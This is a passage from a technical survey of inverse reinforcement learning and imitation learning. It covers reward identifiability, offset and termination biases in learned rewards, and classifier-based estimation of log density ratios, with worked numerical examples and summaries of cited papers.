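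*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes failures to determine the reward in terms of shaping. Two environments leave the reward undetermined if some change to it, other than adding a constant, is potential shaping in both. For example, suppose rain affects how a driver drives, but the driver cannot affect the rain. Adding −5 to every reward on rainy days doesn't change the driver's behaviour in any climate, because the driver receives the penalty regardless. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can determine the reward if part of the state evolves independently in this way.

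Such an ambiguity may be harmless, though, because an observer who only wants to predict the driver's behaviour in another climate does not need to know whether the driver dislikes rain. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank test for this weaker goal. If watching an expert in the new environment would not narrow the family of possible rewards further, every reward that fits the old environments also gives the right policy in the new one. They illustrate this with a grid world in which wind pushes the agent. Four experts, each facing a different distribution of winds, never determined the reward uniquely, and adding more experts did not narrow the possibilities further. But rewards that fit all four experts gave the right policies under new wind distributions.

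The same pattern appeared in a model of company investment, where productivity varies on its own. Two environments gave a rank of 552 instead of the required 799, yet the fitted reward predicted investment in a third environment with much more variable productivity. Assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features (sales, existing capital and new investment) determined it exactly, including its constant, because no weighted sum of these features is a nonzero constant.

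Passing the rank test also does not guarantee a precise estimate. When the discount factor falls from 0.9 to γ', the two-state expert's log odds of heading for B become 1.39 − (0.9 − γ')d. If the original policy is known exactly and γ' is 0.5, about 29 observed choices estimate d with a standard error of 1. At γ' = 0.89, the same precision requires about 62,000 choices, although the rank is still 3. When the transition probabilities are estimated, the computed rank can also be too high, because a small error can make dependent equations look independent. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a safety margin that depends on the size of the error.

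All of this assumes the experts share one reward. If two drivers in different cities have different tastes, the equations combine their tastes with the differences between the cities and may give a reward that neither driver has. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one expert adapt as its environment changes, which avoids the problem if the expert's tastes stay the same.

### Deadlines and rewards that change over time

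A deadline can help distinguish between rewards, as a second environment can. Suppose the two-state expert acts for ten steps and receives no reward after the tenth. On the last step only immediate reward matters, so an expert with the state-only reward chooses each action half the time, while one with the reward log π still favours the action that leads to B. Cao and colleagues prove that if the reward never changes and the observer knows the reward for the final state, a long enough horizon can determine even an action-dependent reward up to a constant. In a deterministic environment, this works if every state can be reached from every other and the lengths of round trips have no common factor greater than 1. The delivery driver example fails again, because every round trip from the depot takes an even number of steps.

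If the reward may change at every step, the deadline no longer helps, because the observer can choose a new function v for each step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study two assumptions that narrow this larger family. One is *sparsity*, which means that the reward changes rarely. Their algorithm finds the longest final stretch that a single reward can explain, then repeats this on the earlier steps. They prove that this finds a reward with the fewest possible changes.

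They tested it on a grid of 25 squares over 50 steps, which leaves 1,250 values of v undetermined without the assumption. The true reward changed five times. Given the expert's exact policy, the algorithm found all five changes for each of ten random rewards. Estimating the policy from demonstrations took a great deal of data:

| Trajectories | Average number of changes found |
|---|---|
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |
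| 2,000,000 | 4.1 |
| 800,000 | 3.0 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 |

With less data, the algorithm must allow for larger errors in the estimated policy, so a reward with fewer changes can explain the demonstrations. An observer with 200,000 trajectories would wrongly conclude that the expert's goals had changed about once.

The sparsity assumption can select the wrong reward even when the policy is known exactly. Suppose the two-state expert earns 1.54 more for each step in B than in A, plus a bonus of 1.54 for ending in B. The bonus makes the expert head for B 80 percent of the time on the last step, as it does on earlier steps. An observer who does not know about the bonus can explain this behaviour with the reward log π and no changes. That is the simplest explanation, but it gives the wrong prediction after the actions are swapped.

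The other assumption is *low rank*, which means that the reward at every step is a weighted sum of the same few features, with weights that may change over time. The observer does not need to know the features. Placing the rewards for each step side by side gives a matrix whose rank is the number of independent features, so Shehab and colleagues look for the lowest-rank matrix that fits the policy. Because minimising rank is hard, they minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard convex substitute that may not give the lowest rank.

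In one test, an agent valued a home square and a water square by amounts that drifted over time. A reward recovered from the agent's exact policy was used to predict its behaviour in two altered grids, one with barriers and one with squares that were hard to leave. The predictions had log-likelihoods of −1.252 and −1.244, close to the −1.250 and −1.222 obtained with the true reward. MaxEnt IRL with a fixed reward scored −1.324 and −1.328, but a fixed reward cannot represent the drift.

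Low rank does not determine the features themselves, because any reversible mixture of the home and water features describes the same rewards with different weights. Shehab and colleagues aligned their recovered features with the true ones before comparing them, which requires already knowing the true features.

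## What unknown offsets do to a recovered reward

A reward recovered from log probabilities includes an offset that the demonstrations do not determine. On a road map with one starting point, this offset is a single constant, log Z. With several starting points, each has its own constant, and methods that learn a reward for every step can also add an unknown constant to each step. Whether an offset matters depends on which trajectories are later compared.

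### One constant, or one for each starting point

Suppose a driver's rewards are −32 for the river road, −33 for the high street and −34 for the hill road. Then log Z = −31.59, and the log probabilities are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Each log probability is the route's reward minus log Z, so the offset is the same for every route and matters only when comparing a route with an option outside the list. If working from home has a reward of −10, the driver prefers it to any commute, but an observer who compares −10 with the river road's log probability of −0.41 would conclude that the driver prefers the river road.

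The normaliser also depends on where the trajectory begins, because in a deterministic environment log Z is the soft value of the starting state. Suppose the driver sometimes stays in a nearer suburb, with two routes to work worth −10 each. From there, log Z is −9.31 and each route has a log probability of −0.69. These routes look slightly worse than the river road, which has a log probability of −0.41, although their true reward is 22 higher. Their log probability is lower only because the driver splits evenly between two equally good routes.

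This error affects comparisons between trips that start in different places, such as when an engineer ranks recorded trips from all over the city or someone decides where the driver should live. It does not affect a driver who cannot choose where to start, because all the routes available on a given morning share the same offset. In language models, each prompt is a separate starting point, so the error also affects comparisons between answers to different prompts.

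*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) contains a related theorem. Ignoring transitions that can never occur, two rewards give every trajectory the same total, whatever its start, only if they differ by potential shaping with a potential of zero at every starting state. A MaxEnt expert's demonstrations do not determine the potential at those states, so they are not enough to compare the starts. A reward built from shared features such as minutes and turns allows the comparison, provided the driver has no separate preference for either starting point.

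### A constant on every step

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that under certain conditions their method recovers a state-only reward up to a constant added at every step. In their plots comparing recovered and true rewards, they shift all the rewards to the same average and treat the shift as harmless. A classifier trained on unequal numbers of expert and baseline samples can also add a constant to every step.

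If every episode (one run from start to finish) lasts N steps, adding a constant c to the reward at each step adds cN to every undiscounted total, so the comparison between trajectories does not change. This also holds if the constant varies by time step. If episodes never end and rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, the constant adds c/(1−γ) to every total.

When episodes differ in length, adding a constant to the reward of each step shifts the agent's preference toward short or long ones. Suppose two paths are equally good, one with 5 steps and one with 10, and we subtract 0.5 from the reward of each step. The short path loses 2.5 and the long one loses 5, so a MaxEnt agent without discounting takes the short path e^2.5 ≈ 12.2 times as often as the long one. Adding 0.5 instead makes the long path 12.2 times as likely. Discounting weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. If the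 agent's only choice is which path to enter, and the paths have equal discounted rewards at γ = 0.9 before the offset, the ratio is still 3.4 to 1.

An expert who chooses between paths of different lengths reveals the constant added to the reward at each step. If the expert takes a short path and a long path equally often, a reward that fits this behaviour stops fitting once someone subtracts 0.5 per step. When all the demonstrations have the same length, the constant remains unknown, which causes trouble when someone later uses the reward for a task where lengths vary.

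### The potential at the end of an episode

Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding c to every reward is the same as potential shaping with the constant potential Φ = c/(γ−1), because γΦ − Φ = c. Potential shaping does not change the optimal policy, so it seems that adding a constant at each step should be harmless in every task.

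The argument fails at the last step. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the shaping terms over an episode that ends in state s_N:

shaped total = original total + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent's actions can affect where and when the episode ends, but not Φ(s₀). Grześ gives an example with two final states, where entering the first earns 0 and entering the second earns 100. If their potentials are 1,000 and 10, the shaped rewards for entering them are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the worse state has the higher shaped reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.10. His earlier proposal to give no shaping reward on the final transition does not solve this, because the states just before the end can have the same unequal potentials.

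His remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. Müller and Kudenko state the same requirement and also apply it to training episodes that stop after a fixed number of steps. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, the identification theorems of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour and of Shehab and colleagues likewise set the free function to zero after the last step.

With γ = 0.9, subtracting 0.5 per step corresponds to a constant potential of 5. Proper shaping subtracts 0.5 on each ordinary step and 5 on the last one, where the potential drops to zero. The discounted total is then −5 for an episode of any length, so shaping gives the agent no reason to end the episode sooner or later. A plain constant subtracts only 0.5 on the last step, which makes ending early attractive. The 4.5 difference is the discounted total of subtracting 0.5 on every step after the end, forever.

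When all episodes have the same length, a constant per step satisfies the condition. Without discounting, the potential is 0.5 times the number of steps remaining, which falls by 0.5 at each step and reaches zero at the end. No such potential exists when the length depends on the agent's choices.

### Log probabilities and quitting early

The probability of a discrete action is at most 1, so its logarithm is never positive. For an agent that maximises only the sum of log π_E, another step therefore never raises the total and usually lowers it.

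Suppose an expert works on a task of at most ten steps. At each step it can continue in either of two ways, with a probability of 45 percent each, or quit, with a probability of 10 percent. If the log probabilities are used as rewards, each step of continuing earns −0.80 and quitting earns −2.30. Continuing for all ten steps gives a total reward of −7.99, so an agent that maximises reward alone quits at once, even though quitting is the expert's least common choice.

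The MaxEnt model attributes the expert's behaviour to reward plus an entropy bonus, and the incentive to quit disappears when the learner receives that bonus as well. The soft value of log π_E is then zero in every state, because the action probabilities sum to one. A learner that copies the expert loses 0.95 per decision on average in reward and gets exactly 0.95 back as entropy. A finished episode is also worth zero, so stopping has no advantage over going on. The bonus must have the right weight, however:

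| Weight on the entropy bonus | Chance of quitting at the first step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 59% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.9% |

Without the bonus, the learner looks for the single most probable trajectory, which is to quit at once. That has a probability of 10 percent, while each of the 1,024 ways of completing the task has a probability of 0.03 percent, although together they make up 35 percent. If the MaxEnt assumption is literally true, the expert's reward for quitting at once is 5.7 higher than for any one complete run, and the expert carries on only because there are so many ways to do so. If the two ways of continuing are really two lanes of one road, the low reward for continuing comes from counting the lanes separately.

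Language models, which write text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), have the same bias in their log probabilities. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) note that maximising the summed log probability of the tokens favours short answers. They subtract the log probability under an earlier version of the same model and say this cancels the length bias.

The difference can be positive or negative, so it no longer penalises every token. It can still favour one length over another. In the ten-step task, if the baseline picks each of the three actions a third of the time, continuing earns +0.30 and quitting earns −1.20. An agent that maximises reward alone therefore never quits, whereas the expert quits before the end 65 percent of the time.

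### Survival bias in imitation learning

The sign of the reward turned out to affect a popular family of imitation methods. *Adversarial imitation learning* trains a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability D that a state and action came from the expert and not from the learner. It then trains the learner on a reward computed from D, and alternates between the two. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, noticed that these methods implicitly give a reward of zero to everything after the end of an episode. The choice of formula then has consequences that do not depend on what the discriminator has learned:

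| Reward | Sign | Effect on the learner |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | Never negative | Prolongs episodes (survival bias) |
| log D | Never positive | Ends episodes early (termination bias) |
| log D − log(1 − D) | Either | Often ends episodes early at the start of training, when the discriminator easily recognises the learner |

Their illustration has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. The learner goes back once from the second state to the first before finishing. A perfectly trained discriminator gives D = 1/2 for the step from the first state to the second and 2/3 for the step to the goal. With the positive reward, natural logarithms and γ = 0.99, the expert's direct path earns 1.78 and the learner's loop earns 2.44, even though stepping back earns nothing. The direct path earns more only if γ is below about 0.73.

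They then tested the bias on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls over. They replaced the discriminator with an untrained one that output D = 0.5 for every input, so the robot received the same positive reward at each step. With no demonstrations, it scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and did better than behaviour cloning. A good score on Hopper is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned what the expert wants.

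The same bias is a handicap in tasks that reward speed. Kostrikov and colleagues used virtual reality to collect 600 human demonstrations in which a simulated robot arm had to reach a block quickly or push one block next to another. Agents trained with the positive reward completely failed to reproduce the behaviour.

Their solution is to treat the end of an episode as an *absorbing state*, one that the agent enters and never leaves, and to let the discriminator learn a reward for it. Finishing at step T is then worth

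r(s_T,a_T) + γ r(absorbing)/(1−γ)

An unknown constant c now applies to every state, including the absorbing one, so it adds c/(1−γ) to every episode's return and cancels when episodes are compared. With this change, their algorithm quickly learned the robot-arm tasks. Training was much less stable when they computed the second term directly from the formula than when the learner's value estimates included the absorbing state. *LS-IQ* (2023) makes the same correction to a method that learns action values instead of a separate discriminator.

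Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) confirmed the effect on a much larger scale in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks, in five of which better behaviour makes episodes longer. Without an absorbing state, the positive reward did much better than the others on tasks with varying episode lengths, but adding an absorbing state removed this advantage. With the absorbing state, log D − log(1−D) worked best for demonstrations from trained agents, and −log(1−D) worked best for human demonstrations.

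Implementation details can even reverse the bias. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tasks that differ only in whether each step earns +1 or −1. In both, the agent can end the episode early. Two implementations of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) matched the expert when steps earned +1 and did worse than random when they earned −1. A third succeeded with −1 and failed with +1.

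*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that a learned absorbing reward does not handle tasks with several kinds of ending, only some of which count as success. For example, a robot arm may stop because it has placed the block or dropped it, and a single reward for "finished" covers both.

The way an episode ends also gives the learner information. According to the documentation of imitation, a software library for these methods, the learner needs to find only the sign of the reward in two common test tasks, balancing a pole and driving a car up a mountain. The pole task ends when the pole falls and the mountain task ends when the car reaches the top, so the rule for ending already describes the goal. A learned absorbing reward lets all algorithms use this information equally.

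The library's developers therefore recommend a *fixed horizon*, in which every episode runs for the same number of steps even after the pole has fallen. Gleave and Toyer give the same advice for comparing algorithms. By default, the library blocks adversarial training on episodes of varying length. With a fixed horizon, the learner wastes time on steps where its actions no longer matter. The developers accept exceptions, such as a robot that must solve a Rubik's cube and whose episode ends if it falls over, because staying upright reveals little about how to solve the cube.

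### Units and coordinates

For continuous actions, a policy assigns a probability density, which can exceed 1, so its logarithm can be positive or negative depending on the units. If an expert's steering angle follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees), the log density of the expert's own actions averages +0.88 per step in radians and −3.16 per step in degrees. An agent that maximises the sum of these log densities would try to prolong the drive if the angle is measured in radians and to cut it short if it is measured in degrees.

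Changing from radians to degrees subtracts log(180/π) ≈ 4.05 from the log density at every step. This is another constant per step, so it is harmful only when the horizon isn't fixed. A change of coordinates that stretches some actions more than others does more harm, because the offset then varies with the action. For example, recording speed as minutes per kilometre makes a driver who is indifferent between speeds appear to prefer high ones, even when all trips have the same number of steps.

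A ratio of two densities avoids both problems. If a baseline driver steers with a standard deviation of 0.2 radians, the expert's density at the centre is twice the baseline's in either unit, and the log ratio is 0.69. The entropy bonus works for the same reason. It subtracts the learner's log density for an action from the expert's, so the learner maximises the log ratio of the expert's density to its own, and the units cancel.

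## Estimating the log density ratio with a classifier

An observer can estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the baseline's, without estimating either density. Estimating the two densities separately and dividing one by the other is easy with three routes, because the observer can count how often each is taken. But a trip past 100 junctions with two exits each can follow about 10³⁰ routes, so the observer will rarely see the same one twice.

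### Why a ratio is easier to estimate

Dividing the probability of a trajectory under the expert by its probability under a baseline policy b gives

log [p_E(τ)/p_b(τ)] = Σ log [π_E(a_t|s_t)/b(a_t|s_t)]

The starting-state and transition probabilities cancel because the expert and the baseline face the same environment, so the observer doesn't need to know how often the railway crossing closes. If the baseline data come from another city, or from a simulator with inaccurate physics, the transition terms don't cancel and the ratio also reflects how the two environments differ.

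The ratio of two complicated densities can also be simple. Suppose the expert drives like everyone else except at one junction, where the expert turns left 80 percent of the time and other drivers 50 percent. The density of a route depends on the layout of the whole city, but the log ratio takes only three values: 0.47 for routes that turn left there, −0.92 for routes that turn right, and 0 for routes that avoid the junction. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) notes that estimating the ratio is easier than estimating both densities, since they determine the ratio but cannot be recovered from it. Yue, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *OLLIE*, add that dividing separate estimates of the two densities hardly works in high-dimensional or continuous problems, because the errors accumulate.

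*Density Matching Reward Learning* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2016) did estimate a density, by placing a small bump on every state-action pair in the demonstrations and adding the bumps up. It then looked for the reward of limited size with the highest average under that density. The paper's bound on the error in the reward's average value is proportional to the distance between the estimated and true densities. The method did well in small grid worlds, but density estimates of this kind need far more data as the number of dimensions grows. For a task with six numbers for the state and two for the action, dividing each number into ten bins gives 100 million cells.

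### The logit of the best classifier

Take n_E samples from the expert and n_b from the baseline, and mix them. A sample x can be a whole route, a single step or anything else that both sources produce. Logistic regression trains a function D(x), the estimated probability that x came from the expert, by minimising the total log loss. The mixture contains on average n_E p_E(x) expert copies of x and n_b p_b(x) baseline copies, so x contributes

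−n_E p_E(x) log D(x) − n_b p_b(x) log(1 − D(x))

Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives D/(1 − D) = n_E p_E/(n_b p_b), and therefore

log [D(x)/(1 − D(x))] = log [p_E(x)/p_b(x)] + log(n_E/n_b)

The left side is the *logit*, the number a classifier network computes before converting it to a probability. It equals the log density ratio plus the log of the ratio of sample sizes.

Suppose the driver who takes the three routes 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time makes 300 trips, and the baseline picks routes at random:

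| Route | Expert trips | Baseline trips (of 300) | Logit | Baseline trips (of 1,200) | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River road | 180 | 100 | 0.588 | 400 | −0.799 |
| High street | 90 | 100 | −0.105 | 400 | −1.492 |
| Hill road | 30 | 100 | −1.204 | 400 | −2.590 |

With equal sample sizes, the logits equal the log ratios. The gaps between them, 0.693 and 1.099, equal the gaps between the expert's log probabilities, because the baseline assigns every route the same probability. With four times as many baseline trips, every logit falls by log 4 ≈ 1.386, so the gaps stay the same.

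This shift does not affect comparisons between routes, but a classifier of single steps adds it to every step, so the total shift depends on the episode's length. The observer can correct for it by adding log(n_b/n_E), as *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?* (2024) does with an explicit term for the two classes' prior probabilities. Averaging the loss over each class separately also removes the shift.

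The classifier does not have to compute a normaliser. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) note in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* that a sufficiently flexible model trained with the logistic loss learns the ratio itself, while some other classification losses determine it only up to an unknown factor.

The ratio is correct only if the classifier's probabilities are correct, which is a stricter requirement than accuracy. For the river road with equal sample sizes, the correct D is 0.643. A classifier that outputs 0.9 labels the trip the same way, but its logit is 2.197 instead of 0.588. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, a survey of such ratios across the sciences, that a classifier's score needs separate calibration checks before anyone treats it as a ratio.

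### Linearly solvable control

For single steps, the log ratio of two policies mixes immediate reward with future value, just as log π_E does. Uchibe (2017), in *Model-Free Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Logistic Regression*, separates reward from value using the *linearly solvable* MDP, a model from control theory.

In this model, which Todorov (2014), in *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*, sets out in lecture form, the agent chooses the probabilities of the next state directly instead of choosing an action. If it makes no effort, the next state follows the *passive dynamics* b(s'|s), such as the way a pole falls when nobody pushes it. The agent can choose other probabilities π(s'|s), but pays for the difference:

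reward = q(s) − α D(π(·|s)‖b(·|s))

Here q(s) is a reward that depends only on the state, D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and α is the temperature. (Uchibe writes 1/β for α.) Maximising this reward plus γ times the average next value, with a multiplier to make the probabilities add up to one, gives

V(s) = q(s) + α log Σ b(s'|s) exp(γV(s')/α)

π(s'|s) = b(s'|s) exp([q(s) + γV(s') − V(s)]/α)

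Without discounting, the equation for exp(V/α) is linear, hence the name. Discounting makes it nonlinear but leaves the formula for π intact. Taking logarithms of that formula for an expert who behaves this way gives

α log [π_E(s'|s)/b(s'|s)] = q(s) + γV(s') − V(s)

The two-state example shows how this separates reward from value. A random baseline moves to B half the time and the expert does so 80 percent of the time, so with α = 1 the log ratio in either state is 0.470 for a move to B and −0.916 for a move to A. As before, with γ = 0.9, the gap of 1.386 means that V is 1.54 higher in B than in A. Because the log ratios are the same in both states, q(s) − V(s) is also the same in both, so q is 1.54 higher in B as well, which is the state-only reward found earlier.

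The model's key restriction, according to Dvijotham and Todorov (2012) in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, is that noise and control must act in the same subspace, so the agent can push the system only in directions in which noise also pushes it. The model also assumes that the agent can change the odds of any chance event by accepting a penalty, which is the flaw in the naive MaxEnt formula. Neither limitation matters in a maze where each action leads to a different square, because choosing the next square is then the same as choosing an action. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* starts from this case.

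It does matter when an agent can choose whether to gamble but not whether to win. In the earlier gamble, which pays 2 or −100 with equal chance, both the expert and a baseline that picks actions at random win as often as they lose, however often they gamble. The ratio of expert to baseline probability is therefore the same for winning as for losing, so the relation gives both outcomes the same value. Uchibe's lecture slides, *確率推論による順・逆強化学習* ("forward and inverse reinforcement learning by probabilistic inference"), give a second version of the relation for data that include the actions. This version avoids the error by using the ratio of action probabilities and averaging V(s') over the real transition probabilities.

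### From a likelihood to a ratio

Dvijotham and Todorov (2010) were the first of these researchers to apply the model to IRL, in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*. They pointed out that the policy determines both the cost and the value function in this model, though with discounting it determines them only up to a constant. They fitted V by maximum likelihood, which requires knowing the passive dynamics and summing over all possible next states for every observed state. According to the patent *Inverse reinforcement learning by density ratio estimation*, they replaced the integral in continuous problems with a sum over a grid, which is not feasible in high dimensions.

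Uchibe and Doya (2014), in *Inverse reinforcement learning using Dynamic Policy Programming*, avoided the sum by estimating the ratio from two datasets and then fitting the cost and value functions to it by least squares. Their patent describes a test on people learning to balance a pole, and reports that the estimated costs predicted performance in new trials and conditions satisfactorily. Uchibe's slides say that seven people each did 15 trials with a 73-centimetre pole and 15 with a 29-centimetre pole. The slides also describe a rat that learned to press the correct lever in response to a tone, and whose behaviour was recorded before and after learning. With the earlier behaviour as the baseline, the log ratio shows how training changed the rat's choices, and habits that stayed the same cancel.

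### Two classifiers instead of one density

Uchibe's method, LogReg-IRL, replaces the least-squares fit with a second classifier. The relation above needs the probability of s' *given* s, but a classifier that sees pairs (s,s') estimates the ratio of their joint probabilities, which also reflects how often each source visits s:

log [p_E(s,s')/p_b(s,s')] = log [p_E(s)/p_b(s)] + [q(s) + γV(s') − V(s)]/α

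The method therefore works as follows:

1. Train a classifier to tell the expert's states from the baseline's. Its logit f(s) estimates the state term.
2. Train another classifier on pairs of successive states, and require its logit to have the form f(s) + r(s) + γV(s') − V(s), where r and V are neural networks.
3. Keep r as the reward and V as the value function, both in units of the temperature, which the method does not estimate.

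The fixed form of the second logit separates reward from value, because r depends only on the current state and the effect of the next state must come from V. Neither classifier needs a transition model, a normaliser or repeated solutions of the forward problem. The data can be isolated transitions without recorded actions, whereas most versions of MaxEnt IRL need whole trajectories.

Unequal sample sizes shift both logits by the same log(n_E/n_b), so the shift cancels and does not affect r. If the observer skips the first classifier, the shift no longer cancels. Uchibe's formulas include a correction for sample size, although the loss he gives would not need one because it averages each class separately. The correction is zero in his experiments because the datasets were the same size.

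### Atari and Reversi

Uchibe recorded 1.5 million frames of three people playing six Atari games: Boxing, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. A player who presses buttons at random loses too soon to reach most of the game, so he built the baseline by taking one random action in the simulator from each state a person had reached and recording what came next. Because the expert and the baseline then start from the same states, f(s) is zero and the first classifier is unnecessary. Uchibe notes that this kind of sampling isn't always possible outside a simulator.

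He then trained game-playing networks with different combinations of reward and starting value function. In all six games, the best combination used the game's own score as the reward and started the network's value function from the learned V. It learned much faster than the same network starting from zero. Uchibe remarks that starting from V is essentially equivalent to potential shaping with V as the potential. The strongest Atari result is therefore evidence about the learned value function rather than the learned reward. Networks trained on the learned reward ended with lower scores, which he attributes to imperfect human play. Those that also started from the learned V slightly outscored the people on Enduro and Seaquest.

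The Reversi experiment tests the reward more directly. Three fixed programs played one another: a random player, one with hand-set weights for each square, and one with evolved weights. The winners' moves served as expert data, and games between two random players as the baseline, with 100,000 transitions in each set. Estimating the reward took these times:

| Method | Hours |
|---|---|
| LogReg-IRL | 4.5 |
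| Model-based deep MaxEnt IRL | 38.5 |
| Sampling-based MaxEnt IRL | 1.7 |

The model-based method must solve the forward problem after every reward update. The sampling-based method estimates neither a state ratio nor a value function, and players trained on its reward were slightly weaker than those trained on the model-based reward. LogReg-IRL is faster than the model-based method, and players trained from scratch on the two rewards showed no significant difference.

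The best Reversi players trained on the learned reward and started from the learned value function, V. They beat players trained on the actual result of the game, even those that also started from V. Uchibe suggests that the learned reward helps because it gives information on every move, whereas the result comes only at the end. Across both experiments, starting from V gave the most consistent gain. Most other IRL methods don't estimate a value function, so they can't provide this gain.

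Uchibe calls it a major limitation that the reward and value "severely depend on the choice of the baseline dataset." The relation holds only if b describes the behaviour from which the expert is penalised for deviating. If the true passive dynamics are b* and the observer uses b, the log ratio contains an extra term, log [b*(s'|s)/b(s'|s)], and the networks r and V fit as much of it as their form allows. A later version, *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters* (2020), uses the learner's own transitions as the baseline, which therefore changes during training.

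### Policies and visit frequencies

Many imitation methods train a classifier on pairs of states and actions without correcting for how often each state occurs. It then estimates a ratio of *visit frequencies*, the discounted share of time that each source spends on a pair:

ρ(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

Writing d(s) for the share of time spent in state s, the log ratio is

log [ρ_E(s,a)/ρ_b(s,a)] = log [d_E(s)/d_b(s)] + log [π_E(a|s)/b(a|s)]

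In the two-state example, the expert spends 80 percent of its time in B in the long run and the random baseline 50 percent:

| State and action | Log ratio of policies | Log ratio of visit frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| A, stay | −0.92 | −1.83 |
| A, switch | 0.47 | −0.45 |
| B, stay | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| B, switch | −0.92 | −0.45 |

In A, the expert most often moves to B, but this action has a negative visit ratio because the expert is rarely in A. The transition probabilities also no longer cancel, because the time spent in B depends on where the actions lead.

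Confusing the two ratios can lead a learner to the wrong policy. A MaxEnt agent whose reward is the log ratio of policies goes to B 80 percent of the time, like the expert. If the reward is instead the log ratio of visit frequencies, with γ = 0.9, the agent goes to B 93 percent of the time, because the state term rewards it again for being there.

Yue and colleagues use the visit ratio as a reward, but replace the entropy bonus for the learner's actions with a penalty equal to the divergence of its visit frequencies from the baseline's. The baseline terms then cancel, so the objective becomes the negative divergence of the learner's visit frequencies from the expert's, which is highest when the two sets of frequencies are identical.

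Visit frequencies have an advantage in long tasks because the visit ratio for a single state and action does not grow with the length of the trajectory. The ratio for a whole trajectory is a product of one factor per step, so it can become very large. The visit ratio is still unreliable for states that the baseline rarely reaches.

### When a classifier finds the task too easy

A classifier learns a density ratio from the samples that are hard to classify. Suppose the expert's samples follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the baseline's follow one with mean 10 and the same standard deviation. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is 10²/2 = 50 nats, where a *nat* is the unit of information for natural logarithms. The true log ratio is 50 − 10x, which is zero midway between the means.

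In 10,000 samples from each distribution, probably none falls on the wrong side of x = 5. A classifier with half the correct slope separates the samples perfectly, and so does one with five times the correct slope, but their estimates of the log ratio at the expert's mean are 25 and 250, while the true value is 50. The loss keeps falling slightly as the slope increases, so the estimate depends mainly on the penalty on large weights or on when training stops. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) illustrates the same problem in ten dimensions, where the logistic loss becomes flatter around its minimum as two distributions move apart.

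Rhodes and colleagues call this the *density-chasm problem* and report that it appears when the divergence exceeds about 20 nats. This threshold is a rule of thumb, since the problem also appears in their illustration, where the divergence is only about 13 nats. The illustration uses a classifier with a single adjustable parameter to compare a very narrow normal distribution with a broad one. Even with 10,000 samples, the estimate was far from the truth, and reducing the error by a fixed amount required multiplying the number of samples.

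Long trajectories reach this point even when each decision differs mildly. If the expert splits 80 to 20 at every junction and the baseline splits evenly, one junction contributes 0.19 nats and a hundred contribute 19. Chen and colleagues show that the average squared ratio grows exponentially with length. Here it grows by a factor of 1.36 per junction, reaching about 2 × 10¹³ after a hundred. A few baseline trajectories then dominate any average weighted by the ratio.

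Classifying single steps keeps each comparison easy to learn from, and the observer can add up the log ratios afterwards. But the errors also add up, so a bias of 0.02 per step becomes 2 over a hundred steps.

### Building bridges between distributions

When two distributions are far apart even for a single sample, Rhodes and colleagues insert intermediate ones between them. With distributions p₀, p₁, …, p_m running from the expert's to the baseline's, the ratios form a telescoping product:

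p₀/p_m = (p₀/p₁) · (p₁/p₂) · … · (p_{m−1}/p_m)

They create the intermediate samples by mixing each expert sample x₀ with a baseline sample x_m as √(1−c²) x₀ + c x_m, where c rises from 0 to 1. For the two normal distributions above, steps of 0.1 in c give nine intermediate distributions with means 1 to 9, each with standard deviation 1. The KL divergence between neighbours is only 1²/2 = 0.5 nats, and even the best classifier misclassifies 31 percent of samples, so the samples contain plenty of information about the slope. Adding up the ten logits gives the log ratio between the endpoints.

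In the experiment with the narrow and the broad distribution, this method was more accurate with 100 samples than a single classifier was with 100,000. In another test, on 320-dimensional normal variables, it accurately estimated a divergence of 80 nats, while single classifiers became very inaccurate above 20 nats.

A weakness of this method is that it evaluates classifiers far from their training samples. In the example, the last of the ten classifiers has to contribute 9.5 of the total of 50 at x = 0, where the expert's samples lie. It was trained only on samples centred on 9 and 10, so it must extrapolate by about nine standard deviations. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (Srivastava, Han and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates the resulting error in one dimension with three intermediate distributions, where each classifier was accurate on its own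 training samples but inaccurate on samples from the two endpoints. Rhodes and colleagues had noticed the mismatch but found no harm from it in their experiments, perhaps because their classifiers shared most of their parameters.

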